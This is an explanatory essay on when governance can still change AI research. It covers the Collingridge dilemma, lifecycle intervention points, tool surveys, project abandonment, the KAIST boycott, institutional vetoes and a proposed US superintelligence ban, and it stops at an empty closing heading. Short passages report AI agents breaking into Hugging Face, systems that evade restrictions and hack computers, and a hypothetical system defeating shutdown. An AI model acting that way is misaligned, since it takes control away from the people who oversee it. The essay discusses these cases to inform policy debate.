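# When governance can still change the course of AI research

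## Stages of AI research and the problem of timing

The governance of AI research consists of the laws, reviews, funding decisions and company policies that shape which AI projects go ahead and in what form. Governments, universities, funding agencies, conferences, companies that build AI models and individual researchers all take part. What they can achieve depends a good deal on when they act. A funder can easily turn down a proposal. A company that discovers a fault in a model with millions of users has to repair it while people rely on the model. If the company has also published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can then copy and modify), it cannot recall the copies.

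Early action has its own difficulty, which is that hardly anybody knows yet what the project will do.

### From question to withdrawal

An AI project passes through a series of stages, together called the research lifecycle. At each stage, people make decisions, use resources and show outsiders more or less of the work.

| Stage | What people decide | What they spend | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
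| Choice of question | Which problem to study, and whether to study it at all | Researchers' time | Usually nothing |
| Funding | Who pays, how much, on what conditions | Little so far; the budget is still a promise | A title and summary for many public grants, little for company projects |
| Design | Data, type and size of model, measure of success | Staff time, data, contracts for computing | Rarely more than a protocol |
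| Training | Whether to continue, adjust or stop a run | Computing time, in very large amounts for the biggest models | Usually nothing until later |
| Internal testing | Whether the model is good and safe enough, and which staff may use it | Testers' time and a later release date | Whatever the developer reports by choice or by law |
| Publication | Which methods, results and data to disclose | Little money, but some of the lead over rivals | The paper, sometimes code and data |
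| Release | Who gets access, and whether through a hosted service or downloadable weights | Servers, support, reputation | The model's behaviour |
| Withdrawal | Whether to restrict or retire a dataset or model | Lost revenue, and users' cost of switching | An announcement, if the owner makes one |

Real projects are less orderly than the table. Teams go back from testing to training, and a company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. In general, though, as a project moves through the stages, outsiders see more of it and the people in charge have less left to decide. An intervention point is any moment at which someone with authority can still stop the project, change it or attach conditions to it.

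### Compliance, risk management and accountability

The tools available at these points are used for compliance, risk management or accountability. Compliance means meeting an existing rule. For example, a laboratory files a form or stays under a limit, and an inspector can check whether it did. Risk management means finding and reducing hazards, whether or not a rule mentions them. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to answer for a decision.

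*Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) separates compliance, "risk and impacts", and "accountability and ownership" in its "hourglass model", a scheme for organisations that was developed with industry partners and tried out at a large Finnish financial company. These are three of the eight items that the scheme applies to each AI system. The separation is useful because a project can do well on one and badly on another. A laboratory may file every document the law requires but never test for the ability that later causes harm. Or its testers may find that ability and report it to managers who have no duty to read the report.

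The three jobs also require different amounts of knowledge. Writing a compliance rule requires foreseeing the harm, at least roughly. Risk management can begin with almost no knowledge of the risks, since learning about them is part of the work. Accountability mostly concerns past decisions, although a manager who expects to explain a decision next year will probably take more care over it now.

### The Collingridge dilemma

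David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Britain, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that avoiding a technology's bad effects requires both knowing that it does or will do harm and being able to change it. These two conditions seldom occur together, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change at the start, but too little is known about its harm to justify changing it. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

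Collingridge used the car as an example. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, engineers and lawmakers in 1908 could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they had no way to foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations could see these problems but found them very hard to change.

Most attempts to escape the dilemma have tried to improve the forecasts. Collingridge thought this hopeless for a new technology, because decision-makers cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone put probabilities on them. He worked on the other half of the problem, how to keep a technology changeable. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little harm and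 they can soon put it right. He treated preferring such decisions as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

Genus and Stirling explain what the advice involves. When nobody can tell in advance how much a correction would cost, the option with low fixed costs is better because less money is lost if it proves wrong. Many small units are easier to adjust than a few very large ones, and keeping several technical options open is safer than depending on one. In an AI project, this might mean running a small pilot before a large training run, or offering the model as a hosted service, which the developer can alter quickly, before releasing any weights.

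Collingridge accepted that all this costs money, and Croy takes the point further. A developer cannot spend its whole budget on detecting and fixing errors, so it must decide how much to spend on correctability. To decide, it must estimate how often errors will occur and how bad they will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. Sometimes, too, the goal is urgent enough that a less flexible route is reasonable. Croy mentions the search for an AIDS cure as an example.

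The objection is sound, but it weakens the strict version of Collingridge's remedy more than the general idea. Croy concludes that developers can partly predict the effects of most technologies, and that they should make sure at least some of the options they pursue can be corrected.

The record of regulation supports this milder reading. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article covering some forty years of environmental and safety policy, the tension between knowledge and control is real but often manageable, because knowledge and control vary independently from case to case. When a new machine emits a familiar pollutant, for example, regulators understand the harm from the start. Nuclear power and civil aviation were hard to analyse, but a small number of competent operators could build in many layers of precaution.

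In that comparison, scientific research is relatively easy to control, even when the risks are obscure. Public agencies fund much of it and review the proposals, the researchers know one another, and a moratorium is possible. Biologists halted early recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI. The companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) largely fund their own research, so a public funder has no grant to withhold. According to the article, public agencies can still influence privately funded work because their decisions carry moral weight with other researchers, but this influence is much weaker than control over funding.

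### Where lock-in comes from

Lock-in occurs when money, skills, infrastructure or users make a research path hard to leave. The historian Thomas P. Hughes described a similar process, which he called technological momentum, in which society can steer a young technology fairly freely but has less and less influence over its course as it matures.

One source is interdependence, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies grow up around the first, so that changing one means changing many. In AI, this happens with foundation models, general models on which other firms build their own products. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that a minor defect in such a model can spread to every setting that uses it. A correction has to reach all of those settings too, and may cause new faults in some of them.

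Scale is another factor. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, the US space shuttle and high-rise housing built from prefabricated systems. Frontier training has all of these features to some degree, and they have become more pronounced. According to figures that Kolt and colleagues cite, the computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024.

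Competition and expert opinion work less visibly. Rivals who all believe in the same future compete to reach it faster and stop exploring alternatives. The specialists best placed to criticise a technology often work for organisations committed to it, and Collingridge thought this made their advice too optimistic and too narrowly technical. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy policy. Planners built power stations in case demand grew, consumers used more because supply was plentiful, and the increased demand seemed to prove the planners right. Data-centre construction could plausibly follow the same pattern.

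These pressures arrive at different times. A team starts building skills and a reputation as soon as it picks its question, spends its money mostly on training, and gains users at release. Publishing a model's weights is the most extreme form of release. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible and notes that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

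### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows how the two halves of the dilemma combine. Suppose a project will cause some harm unless somebody changes it. For a review at each of three moments, the chance of preventing the harm is the chance that the reviewers can see it multiplied by the chance that, having seen it, they can still get the project changed.

| Moment of review | Chance of seeing the harm | Chance of still changing the project | Chance of both |
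|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Training | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| After release | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Of the three moments, training is the best time to intervene. Between proposal and training, the chance of seeing the harm grows by a factor of 2.5, while the chance of changing the project falls by only a third. Between training and release, the chance of seeing the harm grows by a factor of 1.8, but the chance of changing the project falls to a sixth of what it was. In general, waiting is worthwhile as long as knowledge of the harm is growing proportionally faster than the ability to change the project is shrinking.

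The best stage for a check depends on the type of harm and the form of release, and it need not be the middle one. If the harm is familiar and reviewers of the proposal have a better than one-in-three chance of spotting it, the proposal stage beats training. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and has a better than one-in-three chance of still being able to change it after release, the latest check is the best of the three. This variation is a reason to distrust any general rule that earlier is better.

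Several reviews can address more cases than the best single review. The calculation here assumes that a harm stays visible once it appears, and that a project which resists change early also resists it later. The proposal review addresses 0.18 of cases, as before. By the time of training, harms in another 0.3 of cases have become visible, and reviewers can act on six-tenths of these, which adds 0.18. After release, another 0.4 become visible, of which a tenth are still fixable, adding 0.04. The total is 0.40, compared with 0.30 for a single review during training. If the three reviews succeeded or failed independently, the total would be 1 − (0.82 × 0.70 × 0.91), or about 0.48. Real reviews tend to share test methods and blind spots, so 0.40 is the safer estimate.

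Engineers call this layering defence in depth, and Bengio and colleagues organise their research priorities around it. They group the work into assessing risk, building systems safely and controlling them in use. In 2026 they added a fourth area, the resilience of society, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

The arithmetic leaves out the harm people suffer before a late correction takes effect. It also leaves out false alarms. A committee that objected to every proposal would never miss a harm, but it would stop much harmless research.

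### Where the existing tools cluster

Two surveys give an idea of which stages current tools address. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, searched Google Scholar and Scopus for practical aids to responsible AI, such as checklists, bias-detection software and documentation templates. They found 1,313 distinct papers and added the tools listed in five earlier reviews. Screening left 226 tools, which they sorted by the people each tool addresses and by nine stages of development. Only 82 came with any evidence that someone had checked whether the tool was usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence.

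Among those 82 tools, 59.8% dealt with statistical modelling (choosing a type of model and fitting it to data) and 50.0% with data collection. About half dealt with each of data processing, testing and validation. Only 17.1% dealt with the stage the researchers call value proposition, when an organisation asks whether it should use AI for the problem at all, and 32.9% dealt with the next stage, problem formulation. Coverage was also low for the stages after the model is finished, at 23.2% for deployment and 26.8% for monitoring.

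The checked tools also offered little to the people with the power to say no. While 78.0% addressed developers, only 18.3% addressed an organisation's leaders. Only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, involved affected communities in the question of whether to build.

These percentages measure the supply of published tools, not how much people use them. The researchers also coded each tool by the stage it concerns, which can differ from the stage when people start using it. For example, a model card, a short document describing a finished model, counts under statistical modelling, although its readers mostly see it after deployment. The researchers excluded tools meant for governments.

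The other survey, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, covers laws and official documents. Its researchers used a large language model to classify the documents in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and policies maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability (2026)*, which builds on the results, reports over 1,000 documents and explains the scoring. Each document received a mark from 1 to 3 for how fully it covered each of 24 types of risk, and a good mark required specific references and at least several sentences of description. The MIT group divided the AI lifecycle into six stages defined by the OECD, from planning and design to operation and monitoring.

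The documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and with operation and monitoring, and less often with collecting and processing data. The MIT group concludes that current governance favours "downstream controls" over early intervention. That fairly describes what the documents discuss, but counting mentions does not measure legal force. AGORA includes proposed laws as well as enacted ones, and a law about the risks of deployment may require a developer to act before deploying.

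Together, the surveys suggest that technical tools mostly address data and modelling, while legal texts concentrate on the finished system. By the logic of the worked example, both choices are reasonable, because those are the stages at which people can see something. The gap is earlier in the process. Both schemes start when somebody already has an AI system in mind, and neither has a separate stage for choosing a research question or awarding a grant.

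### Acting on thin evidence

Kolt and colleagues make the most developed argument for acting earlier. They treat AI as a complex system, whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that nobody can infer from the parts alone. New abilities can appear abruptly as developers scale up their models. OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical questions, while earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too difficult for AI for several years. Failures can also cascade from one connected system to the next.

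In such a system, they argue, the case for strong intervention may weaken with time, even as the evidence improves. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best in the first days, when officials know least, and achieves little once the infection is everywhere. Someone who waits for full information may understand the problem accurately only after it can no longer be contained.

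The analogy assumes that regulators understand the harm early on. Health officials in the first week of an outbreak already know that infection spreads through contact and that less contact slows it. An early regulator of AI may not know how the harm arises or which measure would stop it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* groups AI with nanotechnology and synthetic biology as weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many activities with quite different dangers. A rule defined by such a name can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. It can also go out of date, as clumsy legal bans on cloning and stem-cell work did when researchers got around them with small changes of technique.

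Kolt and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and recommend rules that adapt to new information. They concede that existing frameworks rarely specify what information should trigger a change. For example, it is unclear what the European Union would need to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list or removing one. Safeguards that are easy to change can also be easy to remove. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was easy to amend, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

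On balance, the objection counts against early, detailed rules that fix a definition before anyone understands the thing defined. It is much weaker against a reviewer who questions a particular project, or a funder who pays in instalments and reviews the work before each payment. Those measures need no general theory of AI, and people can easily reverse them when they turn out to be wrong. Collingridge's advice to keep technologies easy to change applies equally well to the rules for governing them.

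How long the early period lasts is partly an empirical question, and the best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) estimated that the leading models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, on tasks drawn largely from software. At the older pace, the horizon grows between three- and fourfold in a year, compared with about tenfold at the newer one.

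The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be off if METR hired more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains unchecked.

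A time horizon measures what models can do and does not directly measure lock-in. It matters for timing because it shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. At the newer pace, the leading models' horizon would about triple while an ethics committee spent six months on a proposal. It would grow roughly a hundredfold while a legislature spent two years on a bill, if the trend held that long. A review scheduled by date can therefore come several doublings too late, which is a reason to tie some checks to measured ability instead.

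## Refusing or abandoning a research project

The earliest way to change a research project is to refuse it. Researchers can withhold only their own work and cooperation, while a university or company can end its own projects. A legislature can ban the research throughout a country, though legislators usually know the least about what any one laboratory is doing.

### The KAIST boycott

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, one of South Korea's top research universities, opened a Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Local news reports cited by Fortune (2018) described plans to develop software for "AI-based" missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. According to IFLScience, KAIST's announcement, which it later deleted, mentioned an unmanned submarine and "AI-based command and decision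 systems".

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, began asking KAIST about the centre in early March. He waited two weeks, then proposed a boycott. Walsh, Williams and colleagues' *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) had 56 signatories from 30 countries and regions, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known people in the field. None of the signatories was from South Korea. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join any research project that involved it. They would end the boycott when Shin gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

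The signatories planned to release the letter on 4 April, just days before a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. When a reporter contacted KAIST about the letter, the university denied any intention of building such weapons. Shin promised that it would "not conduct any research activities counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh at first replied that this left "some questions unanswered" (*Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, Times Higher Education). By 9 April, seven weeks after the centre opened, he and the other signatories had accepted the pledge and called off the boycott (*Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, Times Higher Education, 2018).

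Earlier campaigns had been larger but achieved less. Thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter in 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and more than a hundred company founders signed another in 2017. Both groups addressed the UN, where any one government can hold up an agreement. The 2018 signatories targeted one university, whose president could meet their demand with a statement. Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* also points to their bargaining power, which came from their future collaboration. KAIST had 60 professors working in AI, all of whom stood to lose foreign partners because of one new centre. The centre was also only six weeks old, so KAIST had little invested in its original plans.

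Hanwha was much harder to influence. Norway had excluded the wider Hanwha group from its state pension fund for making cluster munitions, and the signatories still listed the group as a producer in 2018. An arms maker can probably withstand losing one investor more easily than a university can withstand losing its scientific contacts.

Agreeing required little of KAIST, which said it had never meant to build such weapons, so the effect on the research is hard to judge. Walsh had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. If KAIST's denial was accurate, the boycott won a public commitment but stopped no weapons work. If Walsh's information was right, the projects may have ended, been put under human control or moved elsewhere. The signatories could not tell which of these had happened, because they had asked for assurances but not inspections.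 Discover's headline credits the threat with terminating the project, which the evidence does not establish.

The centre stayed open, and the pledge still allowed it to do a wide range of military work. A system that advises commanders can satisfy the pledge as long as a person keeps control, and the letter does not define "meaningful" control. Walsh thought some military uses of AI were good, such as clearing minefields. The pledge also did not apply to Hanwha, which the researchers said had already developed an autonomous sentry robot, the SGR-A1. The company could continue in its own laboratories or find another partner. Losing KAIST's help with one kind of weapon may have slowed Hanwha's work on it but could not end it.

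### Why organisations drop AI projects

Projects rarely end because of boycotts. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for the more common reasons. They call deciding not to build a proposed system "non-development" and deciding to stop building or using one "abandonment". Neither is good or bad in itself, because an organisation may drop a useful system as well as a harmful one.

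The researchers first searched published research, journalism and industry reports, and found 48 relevant sources. Citations in those led to 32 more, and targeted searches added another 80. From these they drew up six categories of cause. They then looked for the same causes in an incident database and in a survey of people who commission, build or oversee AI systems.

| Cause | Examples | Incident cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
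|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy, misinformation, misuse, job losses | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from users, employees, affected people or outside experts | 48 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection, AI law, industry rules, liability, copyright | 38 | 1 |
| Development problems | No way to measure the target, poor data, weak performance, low uptake in a pilot | 26 | 14 |
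| Resource constraints | Too little money, time, computing or expertise; a cheaper product to buy | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational dynamics | Changed priorities, no backing from leaders, customers who do not want the system | 3 | 9 |

A case can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than the number of cases. The incident figures come from the paper's main text. Its summary table gives different counts (45 cases for stakeholder feedback, 37 for legal concerns, 23 for development problems and 10 for organisational dynamics), but the main pattern is the same.

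The incident cases come from the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies that volunteers contribute to. It had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched the field that describes how the responsible organisation reacted, using words such as "termination", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and found 143 entries. They removed 52 because the entry did not concern an AI system, or because the organisation had only modified the system or later brought it back. That left 91 cases from 2016 to 2025. Organisations had abandoned 85% of these systems after deployment, 5% during a pilot and 5% at the proposal stage.

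The way the database collects incidents strongly affects these figures, in which organisations appear almost never to stop an AI project early and usually to stop for ethical reasons. An incident enters the database only if somebody outside the organisation hears about it, and few outsiders hear about a proposal that a manager turns down in a meeting. The contributors are also looking for harms and controversies, so ethical concerns will be common.

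A rough calculation shows how much this could distort the database's figures. Suppose that 90% of abandoned projects end before deployment. The database would still show 85% ending after deployment if it were about 50 times as likely to record an abandoned system that had reached the public as one that had not. Nobody has measured the real ratio, but 50 is not far-fetched, since most early decisions leave no public trace.

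The survey gives more direct evidence about those early decisions. Chappidi and Singh received 36 complete responses and excluded eight from people who had no part in designing, developing or deploying AI systems. The remaining 28 respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, five that their organisations continued to develop but that they thought should have been abandoned, and 23 that they considered justified. The survey column in the table combines the first two groups.

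Of the 12 abandoned projects, only one had reached deployment. Four ended while the team was still defining the problem, two during data collection, three during evaluation and two while the team was retraining a model. Practical problems were the most common cause. Teams lacked data, could not define success, or lost their managers' support. Ethical concerns contributed to three of the 12 decisions to abandon a project and to none of the five decisions to continue.

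The survey is small, and the researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops, so its percentages are a poor guide to the whole industry. It is better evidence that teams make many early, undramatic decisions that the incident database misses. The causes respondents gave also make sense for early stages, when a system has no users and therefore few critics or legal violations, but the team can already see that the data is missing.

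Checking early whether a target can be measured can save a team from building a model it will later abandon. One survey respondent's team wanted to identify fishing operations with a high risk of labour abuse, but stopped while still defining the problem because it could not measure its target properly. The developers of an algorithm meant to predict criminality had the same difficulty, but abandoned the algorithm only after building it. Other respondents knew, or could have known, that they had no reliable labels for their data, yet they reached the modelling stage before giving up.

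Most respondents said their organisation had no process for deciding whether to build something. Kuehnert and colleagues found a similar gap in published tools, few of which deal with whether to use AI at all. Chappidi and Singh recommend tools that treat stopping as a normal outcome and require teams to write down the full cost of data, staff and maintenance at the start. Cost can persuade teams to stop a project when ethical concerns do not. When Stanford University took its language model Alpaca offline, critics had raised concerns about misinformation, but the university's spokesperson cited the cost of keeping it running.

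The same evidence suggests that many refusals do not last. Chappidi and Singh excluded some incidents because the system had come back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued in Pittsburgh. Malta halted a video-surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Many survey respondents expected their organisations to revisit abandoned projects when they had more time or staff. Three others said it had been cheaper or easier to buy a tool or hire somebody else to build it. Their organisations stopped the development work but did not necessarily stop using AI. Because refusals may not last, Chappidi and Singh also want organisations to record the conditions under which they would restart a project.

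### A protected veto for institutions

A refusal would last longer if somebody had the authority to enforce it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving research institutions that authority, focusing mainly on military uses of AI. Its "institutional veto" is a legally protected power to stop the transfer or deployment of research when there is a credible risk of harm, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance of ethnic minorities or violations of international law.

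Under the proposal, a veto review would begin when a university accepts money from a defence agency, licenses its research, contracts to deploy it, or releases it to a public repository. For a grant, university staff would write a memo on the risks within 10 days, and a committee would decide within 30. A sample charter gives the committee eight members with equal votes: three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer. Five votes would block the project. Researchers could appeal to a separate board, and the committee would reconsider each veto every year. Members would have protection against retaliation, and the community representatives would receive payment and independent legal advice.

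Sahoo and colleagues say the veto should not restrict inquiry or publication, but one of their examples, a sample grant condition, requires the committee to review work on autonomous systems before publication. A university adopting the plan would first have to decide whether to allow such reviews, because delaying a paper is a very different restriction from refusing a weapons contract.

The sample trigger for autonomous systems is also flawed, because it would make a researcher who openly discusses the military use of a method easier to veto than one who keeps quiet about it. The trigger requires a direct application to autonomous weapons and one further sign, which can be defence funding, an approach by a defence organisation, or an explicit discussion of weapons in the publication.

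The argument for the veto rests partly on a small mathematical model. Suppose n people or bodies share responsibility for a project, and each additional one coordinates with the rest with probability α. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then

ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ / n.

With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, ρ is about 0.13. Competing institutions in the model also choose a level of restraint from 0 to 1, and with the default costs and benefits they settle at 0.15. The share of harm prevented is ρ times the level of restraint times the thoroughness of the ethics review, so even a perfect review prevents only about 2% of the harm.

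Sahoo and colleagues then add a veto by setting ρ to 1 and replacing the institutions' own choice with an enforced level of restraint. If that level is 0.9, a perfect review prevents 90% of the harm. This assumes that a committee with a veto will use it and that nobody will get around it. If the committee instead acts in half of the cases that deserve a veto, and developers evade four in ten of its decisions, ρ is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the veto prevents 27% of the harm. That would still be far more than 2%, though all these numbers are illustrative.

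Committees probably would not use the power often. Under the proposed rules for grants, a committee that reaches no decision in 30 days has given permission, so a busy or divided committee would let projects through without a vote. A university that blocks a licence loses income, and the researchers on the committee have to keep working with the colleagues they turn down. Chappidi and Singh's five continued projects show that organisations do override objections. In one, the practitioner warned that the system might invent information, but the client still wanted AI.

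The other problem is evasion. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that people can copy and redistribute code outside a repository's control, lie about their intended use, or set up a committee that formally complies but never blocks anything. A company can also do the work itself, and Hanwha would not have needed a university committee's permission to continue without KAIST.

Historical precedents suggest that controls on technology are weak without the power to enforce them. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities, but it cannot impose sanctions and has to refer violations to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can protect itself or an ally. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The number of nuclear-armed states rose from five to nine, although some forecasts had expected 20 to 30 by the 1980s. Committees that review medical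 research can stop a study, but they cannot control what others do with the published findings. Export controls work on transfers because governments can prosecute exporters, who face up to 20 years in prison in the United States. A university has no comparable power over a company that breaks a licence.

The veto is most plausible where a project needs the institution's signature, as with a defence grant or a partnership. A committee inside KAIST could have read the agreement with Hanwha and set conditions before the centre opened, while Walsh had to rely on press reports and tips. The same committee would have almost no power over a model whose weights were already public.

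Sahoo and colleagues also consider the risk that a government could capture the committees and suppress research into its own abuses. They answer that some risk of abuse is better than the certainty that militarisation will continue unchecked. But they overlook that a captured committee could block critics while still approving weapons. The safeguards they propose, such as narrow triggers, published decisions and annual review, are a better answer to the risk of capture.

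### Banning superintelligence in advance

A legislature can regulate companies that are outside a university committee's authority. US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It had not become law by early December. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

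The bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system would count as superintelligent if it outperformed people in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

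The bill would also immediately pause work with systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

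The broadest part of the bill concerns "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including deployment inside the company that built it.

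In early November Casar called for a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. The day before, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's research. Casar said a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract some Republicans. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader Act, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

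#### The case for acting first

Supporters of a ban argue that superintelligence may be a mistake nobody can correct. If a system can defeat attempts to shut it down, neither discovering the danger after deployment nor passing a law in response will help. So they think the decision has to be made while people are still in control, even though the evidence will then be incomplete. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders tied his proposal to a recent warning of this kind, the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

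Refusing a technology early is also less disruptive, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict. No hospital or bank depends on superintelligence today, so giving it up would not interrupt any service. The KAIST signatories made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. They compared these weapons to blinding lasers, which governments had banned, and wrote that "we can simply decide not to develop them".

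A law could also help companies that would like to slow down but fear their competitors won't. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. It also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who backed an attempt to slow down, provided that other countries did the same. A company that voluntarily stops training risks falling behind competitors that continue. A national law would remove that worry about American competitors, but not about foreign ones.

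#### Defining what is banned

The precursor clause undermines much of this case because it covers systems that already exist. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw today's leading systems, which is a fair reading of the text it quotes. "Greatly accelerate" is open to interpretation, but a model that automates research would qualify under the other half of the phrase, even if it sped research up only slightly.

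A ban on possessing such models would be closer to a mass withdrawal than to an early refusal. Companies and their customers would have to give up tools they already use, and acting early was supposed to avoid that kind of disruption. There may be a case for a ban, but it would have to rest on the danger of present models, not on the argument that nobody yet depends on superintelligence.

The narrower ban would need its own definition, because AI can speed up AI research to many different degrees, from a chatbot that helps an engineer correct a training script to a system that designs, trains and tests its successor without human approval. Congress could draw the line at who makes the decisions, for example by requiring a person to approve each training run. Companies could evade such a rule by having somebody approve everything without reading it, but an inspector could at least check whether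 the approvals took place.

A threshold based on the speed of research would be harder to apply. METR compared progress over many months to make its estimate, and a regulator would need detailed knowledge of the company to separate AI's contribution from that of better ideas, more staff or more computing power. By the time the regulator had established that AI was "greatly" accelerating the work, the acceleration would have been under way for a long time.

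#### Enforcing the ban

The pause at 10²⁵ operations has a practical advantage, because regulators can observe the size of a training run more easily than a model's abilities. A company can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and an inspector can check it against data centre records. The number is only a rough guide to danger, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing.

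Nobody can check a precursor trait in the same way, because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. A laboratory that tests its new model honestly and finds a banned ability already possesses a banned system, so laboratories have a reason not to test unless the law gives them a safe way to report the finding and delete the model.

This bears on another of Reason's objections, that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. If the law covered only intentional violations, a company could escape punishment by training ever larger models and avoiding the tests that would reveal their abilities. The recklessness standard is reasonable when people can tell what the law forbids, but with a phrase as broad as "could lead to", researchers would have to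 guess which projects they might be imprisoned for.

The treaty draft in *Article II*, from If Anyone Builds It, handles the problem more neatly. It defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity, which no one could safely test. But the treaty also sets limits on AI development elsewhere, and it presumes that anyone who exceeds them without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then have to prove only that a developer had broken a limit. The drawback is that some harmless projects would also break the limits.

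The American bill also differs from some related proposals because its central ban is permanent. Hinton and others who signed a statement in October 2025 wanted a prohibition only until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Congress can repeal any law, but with a condition like this, researchers know what evidence would change the decision. Such a condition suits a ban adopted before legislators understand the technology.

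#### Rival countries

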